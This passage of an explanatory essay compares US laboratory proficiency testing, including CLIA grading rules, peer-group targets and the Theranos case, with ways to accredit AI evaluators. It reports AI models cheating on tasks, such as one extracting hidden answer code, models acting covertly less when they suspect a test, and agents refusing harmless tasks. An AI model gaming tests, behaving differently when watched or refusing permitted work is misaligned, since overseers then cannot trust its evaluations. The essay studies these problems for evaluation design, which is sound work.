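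Accidental faults could be another source of samples. Nobody planted the invented user messages in AuditBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues traced their cause and confirmed it by retraining the models. Developers could keep the weights of model versions in which they discover similar accidents and lend them to a provider. With enough of these models, the provider could use them as laboratories use patients' specimens, to check whether different search methods compare in the same way on accidental and planted versions of a fault. The collection would grow slowly and contain only faults that somebody had found.

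## Grading against a true value or against other participants

A proficiency-testing provider has to decide which answers to accept for each sample. It can compare each laboratory's result with a reference value or with what other laboratories reported. American rules allow both, and the choice can determine whether a laboratory passes.

### The federal grading rules

The regulations in eCFR require a provider to send at least five samples for each analyte in each testing event, and to hold at least three events a year, or two for mycobacteria, the group that causes tuberculosis. When the answer is a number, the provider sets a target value and accepts results within a fixed distance of it. A potassium result must be within 0.3 mmol/L of the target, and a glucose result within 8 per cent or 6 mg/dL, whichever is greater. The 6 mg/dL limit matters at low concentrations, where a percentage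 alone can be stricter than medical care requires or instruments can achieve. At 40 mg/dL, for example, 8 per cent is only 3.2 mg/dL.

A sample counts only if enough laboratories agree on the result. The provider looks for agreement among at least 80 per cent of all participants, or 80 per cent of ten or more referee laboratories. It selects the referees from laboratories with at least a year of satisfactory results. It must try both groups before it leaves a sample ungraded.

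The usual pass mark is 80 per cent, or four samples out of five. For ABO blood groups and for compatibility between donor and patient, the pass mark is 100 per cent. A laboratory that returns its results late scores zero. In microbiology, false findings also cost marks:

score = correct organisms reported ÷ (organisms present + incorrect organisms reported)

A laboratory that correctly reports the one organism in a sample but also reports one that isn't there scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 per cent.

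A score below the pass mark is "unsatisfactory". If a laboratory gets unsatisfactory scores for the same analyte in two consecutive events, or in two out of three consecutive events, its performance is "unsuccessful". The first time this happens, CMS may order training or technical help instead of a penalty, unless patients are in immediate jeopardy, the laboratory has a poor record, or it cannot show that it has fixed the problem. If CMS suspends a laboratory's certification for the test, the suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two events in a row before CMS will consider reinstating the certification.

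### The 2022 revision

The analytes and limits are part of the regulations, so CMS can change them only through rulemaking. It proposed a revision in 2019 and published the final version, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), thirty years after the original rules. About 36,000 laboratories had to take part in proficiency testing at the time. The new grading rules took effect on 11 July 2024, according to a CMS memorandum to state inspectors, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024).

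The revision added 29 analytes, removed five and tightened many limits. The earlier limits in this table come from a CDC list and a federal regulation, *42 C.F.R. § 493.931*.

| Analyte | Earlier limit | Current limit |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | ±0.5 mmol/L | ±0.3 mmol/L |
| Triglycerides | ±25% | ±15% |
| Magnesium | ±25% | ±15% |
| Uric acid | ±17% | ±10% |
| Albumin | ±10% | ±8% |
| Haemoglobin A1c | None | ±8% |

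If the target for potassium is 5.0 mmol/L, a laboratory that reports 5.4 would have passed under the earlier limit and now fails.

To choose the new analytes, CMS and CDC started with 199 for which at least three of the eleven existing providers sold samples. They cut the list to 73, mainly by keeping tests that American laboratories performed at least 500,000 times a year, and then considered the effect on patients and the cost. They saw no need to cover every analyte, because a fault in an analyser that measures many substances may show up in the results for any of them. For analytes outside the list, a laboratory must check its own accuracy at least twice a year.

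Troponin, the heart-attack marker, was among the additions. It had come into routine use only after 1992, so for decades no federal rule required proficiency testing for it. Because AI models change much faster than blood tests, a law on AI evaluators should leave the list of behaviours and the limits to a body that can revise them within months.

### How often a weak laboratory passes

If a laboratory gets each sample right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of passing an event of five samples is:

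*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to one event, to three events (a year) and to six events (two years).

| Share of samples right | Passes one event | Fails two or more of three events | Unsuccessful at least once in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 97.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 91.9% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 80% | 73.7% | 17% | 37% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 91% | 99% |

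A laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong will therefore probably go two years without an unsuccessful performance. The rules are lenient partly because laboratories take so many of these tests at once. If a laboratory measures 30 analytes and is right 95 per cent of the time on each, it has about an even chance of at least one unsatisfactory score in each testing event. If CMS acted on every unsatisfactory score, it would constantly be responding to failures caused by chance.

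More samples would distinguish good laboratories from weak ones much better. With 50 samples and a pass mark of 45, a laboratory that is right on 95 per cent of samples would pass 96 per cent of the time, while one that is right on 80 per cent would pass only 5 per cent of the time.

The odds are different when errors are not independent. An analyser that always reads potassium 0.5 mmol/L too high will fail on nearly every sample, so five samples are enough to reveal the problem. Proficiency testing is therefore better at finding a constant bias than occasional mistakes, as long as the target does not have the same bias.

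### Targets taken from other laboratories

For numerical results, the regulations allow three kinds of target: the average of all participants after removing outliers, a value from a reference method, or, if no reference method exists, the average of a peer group. A peer group is a group of laboratories that use similar instruments, methods or reagents. The provider may use the average of all participants even when a reference method exists.

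Peer groups are useful when a processed sample affects one instrument and not another, since comparing laboratories with the same instrument cancels out this matrix effect. They also help when methods measure slightly different things. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of tests for antibodies that can make a patient reject a transplanted organ. A sensitive method may detect an antibody that a less sensitive one misses, and each result can be correct for its method. CAP therefore grades these tests within each method's peer group and requires 90 per cent agreement.

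The drawback of a peer group's average is that it includes any error the members share. If a blood sample has a true haemoglobin A1c of 6.5 per cent, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes, and one manufacturer's method reads 10 per cent too high, laboratories using that method will report about 7.15 per cent.

| Laboratory's result | Graded against the peer average (accepts 6.58 to 7.72) | Graded against the true value (accepts 5.98 to 7.02) |
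|---|---|---|
| 7.15, the method's usual result | Pass | Fail |
| 6.50, after the laboratory corrected its calibration | Fail | Pass |

When every other laboratory in a peer group makes the same error, peer grading fails the one laboratory with the right answer. The 2022 revision prevents one version of this problem by forbidding providers to define peer groups by reagent lot. Otherwise, laboratories that bought a faulty lot could be graded only against each other.

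### Haemoglobin A1c

An accuracy-based programme sends samples that behave like patients' specimens and grades every method against the same reference value. The best-known example is testing for haemoglobin A1c, which reflects a patient's average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Laboratories once used methods that gave noticeably different results for the same blood. In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large North American study, showed that patients who kept their haemoglobin A1c lower had fewer complications. Physicians could apply this finding only if their local laboratory's results were comparable to the trial's.

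The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program began in 1996 to align manufacturers' methods with the method used in the trial. CAP's proficiency tests later graded laboratories against reference values for whole blood samples, so a manufacturer could see that its method was biased even when all its customers got similar results. Agreement between methods improved greatly, but proficiency testing deserves only part of the credit, because laboratories cannot redesign the methods they buy and had to rely on manufacturers to do it.

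The federal limit still allows some disagreement. For a patient whose true value is 6.5, one laboratory could report 6.0, below the threshold for diabetes, and another 7.0, above it. Errors of that size would pass in a proficiency test.

### Joint tests by government institutes

AI evaluators have no method like the trial's to align with, but some have tested the same model and compared results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first such exercise by government institutes, in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. They knew two of these were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to learn how to test together.

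| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K), accuracy | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their first results still differed by more than six percentage points. After sharing code and reading one another's transcripts, they found that they had extracted the model's final answers differently and set different limits on output length.

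A grade based on the participants' average would have missed this error. The average of the three original results was 93.7 per cent, and Singapore's result was only about 4 per cent below it, well within the limits for most blood tests. But Singapore's original result implied that the model got 10.1 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 3.8 per cent after the correction. Evaluators who look for deception care about the failure rate, so an error of this kind would matter much more to them than the 4 per cent difference suggests.

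The differences in reading comprehension had another cause. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other two used basic instructions. The three had measured the same model under different conditions, and none had made a mistake, so an average of their scores would not correspond to any condition they tested. The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests and reporting a range of results for different prompts.

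*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the network's second exercise, which tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages.

The third joint testing exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It had one strand on cybersecurity and another on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that three members ran the cybersecurity strand, which the UK institute led. Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. That strand gave two agents 158 tasks, written in English and translated into eight other languages. Two AI judges and human annotators marked each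 transcript as a pass or a fail. The main measure of agreement was the discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judge and the human disagreed.

UK AISI reports that the two agents passed about 57 and 35 per cent of the tasks in their best languages, while pass rates had reached about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The scoring rule also contributed, because an agent failed some of the harmless tasks if it refused them or could not operate the tools. A low pass rate could therefore mean that an agent was unsafe, overcautious or incompetent.

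In a later study of data leaks, the Singaporean and South Korean AI safety institutes (SG AISI and KR AISI, 2026) noted that automated and human scores may differ because people hold different opinions about a task and its context. If so, some of the difference between automated and human scores is not due to error by either the judge or the human.

### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Each company used its own internal tests (OpenAI, 2025). According to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic looked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users),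 self-preservation, and support for misuse, among other behaviours, in simulated settings with some external safeguards switched off.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

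Yet Techzine lists o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models that were more willing to cooperate with misuse. Both descriptions could be true, because a model might resist elaborate tricks and still comply with some plain requests. An exercise in which each company chose its own tests can't show whether they are. If two such evaluators disagree, the cause may be the tests, the scoring or the conditions. Even if they agree on a general pattern, they might not give the same model the same score. To find out whether they would, both companies would have to run the same written test on the same model without seeing each other's results.

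### How the scoring rule changed METR's result

One evaluator can get very different results from the same model and the same transcripts, depending on how it scores them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

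GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it treated cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
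|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the general trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

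Three evaluators who each chose a different rule would have seemed to disagree about the model, even if they differed only on scoring. If all three had used METR's standard rule, they would have agreed on roughly 11 hours, but their agreement would not have made the figure more robust. A provider should therefore fix the scoring rule before a test begins and ask participants to report cheating attempts separately, so that anyone can recalculate the result.

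### Why agreement between evaluators is weak evidence

Agreement is strong evidence that a result is correct only when the participants could easily have made different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators each miss a certain kind of deception in 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same case only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they all use the same AI judge and the judge causes every miss, all three will miss the same case 20 per cent of the time. Adding more evaluators with the same judge would make the consensus look stronger without making it more accurate.

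Shared software has a similar effect. In the first government exercise, the institutes used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and had written some of their code separately. They found the parsing problem because their results differed. In the fraud and leakage strand of the third exercise, Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot and the other participants annotated transcripts. This made the annotations easier to compare, but a fault in the set-up would have affected every participant's transcripts. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, which were more likely to expose such a fault.

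Seah and colleagues improved on the previous exercise by using two AI judges instead of one, although two models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. The human annotators could also see the judges' verdicts. People often defer to an answer they have already seen, so the discrepancy rate may understate how often the annotators would have disagreed if they had scored the transcripts first. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, which is another reason for caution.

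Evaluators that use the same judge model resemble laboratories that use the same analyser. If a provider graded them as a peer group against their own average, the judge's blind spots would become part of the target value. The provider can instead test the judge on transcripts with known content. It can also have human readers score a sample of transcripts before they see the judge's verdicts.

Consensus grading would be most harmful when a behaviour is well hidden. If nine of ten evaluators missed it, the provider would mark the tenth wrong for finding it. If they split more evenly, the provider would leave the sample ungraded, and over time the examination would lose the difficult cases that best distinguish skilled evaluators from the rest.

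The field is also too small for consensus to work well. CMS requires at least ten participants for each analyte before it reapproves a provider's programme, and even ten is too few for the usual outlier rule, which excludes results more than three standard deviations from the average. In a group of ten or fewer, no result can be that far away, however wrong it is, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation. If nine evaluators report that a model deceives in 10 per cent of runs and one reports 60 per cent, the average is 15 per cent. With a limit of ±20 per cent of that average, all ten would fail.

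### What a grade for AI evaluators could use

Models with planted behaviours can avoid these problems because the answer key does not come from the participants. The microbiology formula suits a search for hidden behaviours because it penalises guessing. An AuditBench investigator that made one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as successful, but under this formula it would score 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

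In parasitology proficiency testing, a laboratory neither earns nor loses marks for reporting a parasite that referee laboratories find only in rare numbers. A provider testing AI evaluators could treat a real fault that it did not plant the same way, if independent reviewers confirmed the fault from the transcripts.

When participants report a rate, the limits must allow for chance. Suppose a model deceives in 35 per cent of runs and an evaluator runs it 200 times. The standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. A limit of ±8 per cent of the target, as for haemoglobin A1c, would accept only results within 2.8 points, so a flawless evaluator would fail about 41 per cent of the time. About 1,100 runs would reduce that failure rate to 5 per cent. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, the evaluator would need about 59,000 runs to achieve the same. The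 provider could follow the rule for glucose and accept results within a percentage of the target or a fixed number of points, whichever is greater.

The number of samples is harder to set. An evaluator that needs two weeks to examine a model cannot examine 50 of them for a test, and five samples would give the same weak odds as they do for laboratories. The provider could use many short transcripts to test scoring and a few complete models to test searching, then combine the search results over several years. For behaviours where one miss could be disastrous, it could require every answer to be right, as CLIA does for blood groups, but evaluators would then fail more often by chance. An evaluator that finds such a behaviour 95 per cent of the time would miss it in at least one of five samples about 23 per cent of the time, so a failed evaluator should be retested promptly before it loses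 accreditation.

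## Making sure test samples are handled like routine work

Proficiency testing measures a laboratory's ordinary work only if staff handle the samples in the ordinary way. Staff can usually recognise the samples by their packaging, and they have an incentive to treat them differently because a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose its right to run a test. In the 1988 statute, the U.S. Congress therefore required laboratories, as a condition of certification, to agree to treat the samples "in the same manner as it treats materials derived from the human body". A laboratory may not send the samples to another laboratory for analysis.

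### What the rules forbid

Peterson and colleagues write that in the two decades before CLIA, some laboratories ran test samples several times and reported the average, or gave them all to their best analyst. Some compared answers with other laboratories before submitting them.

Averaging repeated readings hides random error. Suppose a laboratory's potassium readings are right on average but scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.2 mmol/L. A single reading will fall outside the federal limit of ±0.3 mmol/L about 13 per cent of the time, and the laboratory will fail about 14 per cent of five-sample events. If it runs each test sample four times and reports the average, the standard deviation halves (0.2 ÷ √4 = 0.1), and it will fail fewer than one event in 10,000, but its patients will still get single readings. The rules therefore allow a laboratory to repeat tests on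 these samples only if it runs patients' specimens the same number of times.

A laboratory that gives every test sample to its best analyst is testing only that person, even though whoever is on duty handles patients' specimens. The federal regulation, *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, requires the people who routinely perform a test to run the samples alongside the regular patient workload, using their routine methods. The person who tested the samples and the laboratory director must sign a statement about how the laboratory handled them.

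Laboratories that compare answers can replace a doubtful result with the one most others got. If the provider grades against the participants' average, comparing answers also shifts that average towards whatever the group agreed on. Reviewers of a 1989 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General suggested varying the codes on the samples so that laboratories could not tell whether they had received the same samples.

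Almost 90 per cent of the state survey staff interviewed for that report believed that laboratories gave the samples special handling, but only 27 states had evidence of it. CAP agreed that it happened but said that it did not turn unacceptable results into acceptable ones. That is probably true of a laboratory whose readings are always too high, since averaging repeat readings leaves the bias in place, but it is wrong about an erratic laboratory like the one in the potassium example. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995), which drew on two decades of reviewing records and inspections, found that special handling sometimes led to worse results because staff had departed from their routine.

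### Referral and its penalties

The duty of equal treatment can conflict with the ban on referral. Many laboratories screen specimens themselves and send the positive ones elsewhere for confirmation. A technician who does the same with a proficiency-testing sample treats it like a patient's specimen but breaks the law. The current regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires the laboratory to follow its usual procedure but stop before referring the sample.

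Under the 1988 statute, CMS had to revoke for at least a year the certificate of any laboratory that intentionally referred its proficiency testing samples to another laboratory. Anyone who had owned or operated a laboratory that lost its certificate could not own or operate another for two years. Intentional violations were also crimes, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first conviction and up to three years for later ones.

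The word "intentionally" gave laboratories little protection. G2 Intelligence's *Focus on Clinical Lab Regulation* (2013) explains that the CLIA programme interpreted it so strictly that sending a test sample to another laboratory for any reason led to the harshest penalties. Because of the bar on owners, a violation by one laboratory in a hospital system put every laboratory under the same owner at risk.

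The House of Representatives debated the problem in September 2012 (*Taking Essential Steps for Testing Act of 2012*, Congressional Record, 2012). Representative Peter Roskam described a hospital in his district where a technician had followed the procedure for patients and sent a test sample to an outside laboratory. The hospital told him that it might have to close its laboratory and dismiss the director. Representative Michael Grimm said that such hospitals could either shut down services such as the emergency room or pay millions of dollars for an outside laboratory. Roskam's account came from the hospital that faced the penalty, and nobody spoke against the bill. But the conflict between the two rules makes such honest mistakes plausible.

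The Act became law that December. It changed "shall" to "may", so CMS could choose whether to revoke a certificate, and it allowed lesser penalties in place of the bar on owners. It also stated that the duty to treat test samples like routine work never permits referring them to another laboratory. In 2014 CMS created three categories of sanctions, according to Hall Render's *CMS Publishes Final Rule on Enforcement Actions for CLIA Proficiency Testing Referral* (2014). The harshest applies to repeat referrals and to laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their own.

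CMS also proposed a narrow exception for laboratories that sent a sample out under their written procedures for follow-up or confirmatory tests. According to the National Law Review, CMS would treat such a referral as "improper" rather than "intentional", provided the laboratory had not made another in the previous two survey cycles.

### Theranos

The blood-testing company Theranos claimed that it could run many tests on a few drops from a finger. It used its own device, the Edison, for some patients' tests and other manufacturers' analysers for the rest. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that staff had divided some proficiency-testing samples early in 2014 and run them on both kinds of machine. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker of prostate cancer. When an employee asked which results to report, the company's president,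 Sunny Balwani, replied that the samples should never have been run on the Edison. Former employees said that he told them to report only the results from the other manufacturers' machines.

CMS requires proficiency testing only on the system that a laboratory mainly uses for patients. A laboratory with two machines therefore doesn't have to test both, but it can't choose one that it doesn't use for patients. Theranos denied breaking the rules and argued that its device had no peer group because no other laboratory used it. The lack of a peer group makes grading difficult for a provider that compares laboratories with their peers, but it doesn't justify submitting results from a different machine.

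Tyler Shultz, an employee of the company, complained to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name in March 2014. An official replied that what he described sounded like "a form of PT cheating". Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, complained to CMS in September 2015, and inspectors visited that autumn.

In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its laboratory in Newark, California, had serious deficiencies in five areas: haematology, its analytic systems, its director, its technical supervisor and its testing staff. One set of deficiencies put patients in immediate jeopardy. The mishandling of proficiency-testing samples was not one of the five areas. The inspection report showed that Edison devices had often failed the laboratory's own quality control, so its daily records contained evidence of problems that was missing from its proficiency-testing scores.

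Theranos voided two years of Edison results. In July 2016 CMS revoked the Newark laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for two years. The company closed its laboratories that October, and in a 2017 settlement with CMS it agreed to stay out of the laboratory business for two years. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients.

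The scores from the commercial analysers may have been accurate, but they measured the wrong machine. An outside provider sees only the answers, so it could not have known this. The testing scheme depended on employees who knew which machine had run each sample and were willing to report it.

### Open and blind testing compared

In blind proficiency testing, the provider disguises its samples as ordinary patient specimens. In the 1970s the CDC sent laboratories identical samples both openly by mail and in disguise. Most laboratories performed acceptably on the mailed samples, but many did poorly on the disguised ones. In *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982) similarly concluded from three further years of CDC surveys that good results on mailed samples did not necessarily mean good results on routine specimens.

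The best-known study appeared in *JAMA* in 1985. Hansen, Caudill and Boone, of the CDC, tested 13 laboratories that screened urine for 262 methadone clinics, which treat opioid addiction. The researchers prepared samples with and without drugs, and the clinics submitted them as patients' specimens. The table gives the range from the best laboratory to the worst.

| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
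|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

Laboratories' miss rates for cocaine ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Hansen and his colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Open testing produced much better results. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that 465 laboratories in CAP's most recent quarterly survey had been right 94.9 per cent of the time.

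These figures come from different laboratories and different samples, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of disguising samples. Thirteen laboratories with clinic contracts may not represent the rest, and the ranges give only the extremes. Differences in effort may not explain the whole gap. A laboratory might run one cheap screening test on a clinic's urine sample but confirm the result when it knows the sample came from an examiner. That would still be unequal treatment, but the remedy would be a better contract rather than more careful staff.

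Other evidence is more favourable to open testing. Rej, who worked for New York State's health department, describes a scheme in which laboratories measured blood gases in mailed samples and in samples that inspectors brought on unannounced visits. The average score was 91.6 per cent by mail and 87.6 per cent on site. Staff have time to recalibrate an instrument or replace an electrode before a mailed test but not during a surprise visit. They still knew that the inspectors' samples were tests, so the four-point gap may understate the effect of special care.

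New York's inspectors also collected patient specimens after laboratories had reported the results, and the state measured them again by reference methods. The laboratories could not have given these specimens special care, because they had already finished testing them. The study covered more than 200 laboratories and measured cholesterol and the asthma drug theophylline. For theophylline, routine work was substandard at every laboratory where proficiency-testing results had predicted it would be, and sound at 94 per cent of the laboratories predicted to be sound.

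The kind of test probably explains the difference. Automated cholesterol measurements leave little room for extra effort, whereas laboratories screening for drugs in the 1980s often had to choose how far to pursue a doubtful result. Searching an AI model for deception leaves even more room for extra effort.

### Why blind testing is rare

A blind test of a hospital laboratory needs an invented patient, a realistic order and a physician or clinic willing to take part. Someone must also keep the false result out of medical records and bills. Staff may still recognize the specimen as a test. Peterson and colleagues note that proficiency-testing samples usually come in different containers and that some are freeze-dried, so staff must add liquid before testing them. Boone and colleagues still recommended blind surveys wherever they were logistically feasible, but the CDC considered extensive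 blind testing impractical on a national scale.

Blind testing is a better check on the whole service, but its failures are harder to diagnose. The test sample goes through reception, testing and reporting like any other, so a wrong result may come from a mislabelled tube rather than a faulty analyser.

Blind testing works best where one organisation controls the supply of specimens. American federal agencies that test their employees for drugs have had to include disguised samples since 1988, and an employee's urine sample needs no medical history. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a blind programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center that covers toxicology, firearms, fingerprints and several other sections. Before it began, staff studied how real evidence reached each section so that the invented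 cases would look the same. Houston runs these tests in addition to the open ones that its accreditation requires.

### When the evaluator recognises the test

An AI evaluator could give a test model with a planted behaviour its best investigator, three extra weeks and tools that it never uses for clients. Its score would reflect its best work rather than what a developer gets for an ordinary fee. An equal-treatment rule would have to fix the staff hours, number of runs, tools, judge model and level of access, based on the evaluator's recent commercial work. If nearly all that work is black-box, success with access to a model's activations should not count towards the same certificate. Evaluators' computer logs would make many of these comparisons easy, but they won't record how much thought someone gave a transcript.

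A ban on referral should be drafted more carefully than the one Congress passed in 1988. Many evaluators use another company's model as their judge, so sending it transcripts is part of their routine method. Sending transcripts to a rival evaluator for a second opinion is routine only if the evaluator also does that for clients. The rule should define which outside services count as referral and what happens after an honest mistake. The provider can also discourage evaluators from comparing answers by giving them different planted behaviours, though it would then have to show that the behaviours were equally hard to find.

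Blind testing would require a developer to commission an evaluation of a model with a planted behaviour as if it were an ordinary job. The test would be hard to disguise because the field is small and a major developer's new model is hard to imitate. An evaluator might notice that the model was too weak or that its training had left traces. The developer would also learn how good its evaluator was before anyone else did.

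New York's method of using real patients' specimens may be more practical. An accreditor could pick a finished evaluation at random and have independent readers rescore a sample of its transcripts. If the developer had kept that version of the model, another team could repeat some of the runs. This would check an evaluator's routine scoring without the need to disguise a test. It would not reveal a behaviour that both teams missed, so the scheme would still need models with planted behaviours.

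### When the model recognises the test

No laboratory rule covers a specimen that changes because someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognizes an evaluation, the evaluator can follow every rule, score every transcript correctly and still report a rate that is wrong for ordinary use.

Apollo Research and OpenAI gave evidence of this in September 2025, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. In one experimental training run, the share of cases with such mentions rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Other training methods may produce a different rise or none.

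The researchers also changed the models' reasoning to state that they were, or were not, being tested. Models acted covertly less often when it stated that they were and more often when it stated that they were not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that recognising a test affects behaviour, because tests that are easy to recognise might also give models less reason to misbehave.

Developers now report such measurements in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from September 2025, reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activations associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The two companies used different situations and counting methods, so we cannot tell which model was more aware by comparing 13 with 20.6 per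 cent.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo had tested early versions and found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered the results weak evidence either way. Laboratories similarly reject a damaged specimen instead of reporting a number, and an accreditation scheme should allow evaluators to do the same without losing marks or their fee.

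Evaluators cannot simply discard the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. Suppose a model deceives in 10 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1 per cent when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 90 runs out of 100 but writes this down in only 20 of those 90.

| Runs | Number | Expected deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a test and writes it down | 20 | 0.2 |
| Suspects a test but does not write it down | 70 | 0.7 |
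| Suspects nothing | 10 | 1.0 |
| **All runs** | **100** | **1.9** |

The measured rate is 1.9 per cent. Excluding the 20 runs in which the suspicion is visible raises it only to 2.1 per cent (1.7 ÷ 80). If users' requests never look like tests, the rate after release will be 10 per cent.

Evaluators mainly respond by making tests harder to recognise. They build test scenarios from real conversations and working software, and remove details that would be odd outside a test. Some also measure a model's awareness of being tested, by reading its reasoning or examining its activations, and check whether its behaviour changes when they suppress that awareness.

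Nobody has established how often models recognise a test without writing it down. Tools that read activations may miss some of this awareness, and suppressing it may alter other parts of the model's behaviour. If a model mentions suspecting a test less often, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may have stopped mentioning its suspicions. Unvoiced awareness can also distort the answer key for a model with a planted behaviour. If the model recognises the provider's own measurements as tests, the rate recorded in the key may be too low.

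## Examining individuals who read Pap smears

CLIA's proficiency tests normally grade the laboratory rather than the people who run the samples, but Pap smears are the exception. The 1988 statute called for regular checks on the "individuals involved in screening or interpreting" them, and since 2005 nearly everyone in the United States who reads Pap smears has had to pass a test each year. This is the closest precedent for certifying individual AI auditors.

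### The examination

The regulations in eCFR give each reader ten glass slides and no more than two hours. The test takes place at the reader's own laboratory. The reader assigns each slide to one of four categories:

- **A:** unsatisfactory, for example because the slide has too few cells or blood hides them
- **B:** normal, or with harmless changes such as inflammation
- **C:** a low-grade lesion, meaning mildly abnormal cells
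- **D:** a high-grade lesion or cancer

Every set includes at least one slide from each category. Three pathologists must agree on the correct answer for a slide, and a tissue biopsy must confirm any lesion.

A correct answer earns 10 points, and the pass mark is 90. Under the scoring rules in eCFR, the points for a wrong answer depend on the mistake and the reader's profession. In this table, the pathologist's points come first and the cytotechnologist's second.

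| Correct category | Reader answers A | Reader answers B | Reader answers C | Reader answers D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (unsatisfactory) | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| B (normal) | 5 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| C (low-grade) | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 10 |
| D (high-grade) | 0 / 0 | −5 / −5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

Cytotechnologists get full marks for recognising a lesion of either grade because they pass abnormal slides to a pathologist, who makes the diagnosis. Pathologists must also get the grade right.

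A pathologist who reads nine slides correctly but calls a high-grade lesion on the tenth slide normal earns 90 points for the correct answers, loses 5 for the mistake, and fails with a score of 85. A cytotechnologist who makes the same mistake also fails.

The opposite mistake is penalized much less. A pathologist who calls one normal slide high-grade scores 90 and passes. Anyone sure of nine slides and unsure of the tenth can therefore guarantee a pass by calling it high-grade, and a cytotechnologist can do this with two slides. In everyday work, the same habit would send healthy women for unnecessary biopsies.

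Readers who fail get further attempts, with stricter consequences each time.

| Attempt | Test | If the reader fails |
|---|---|---|
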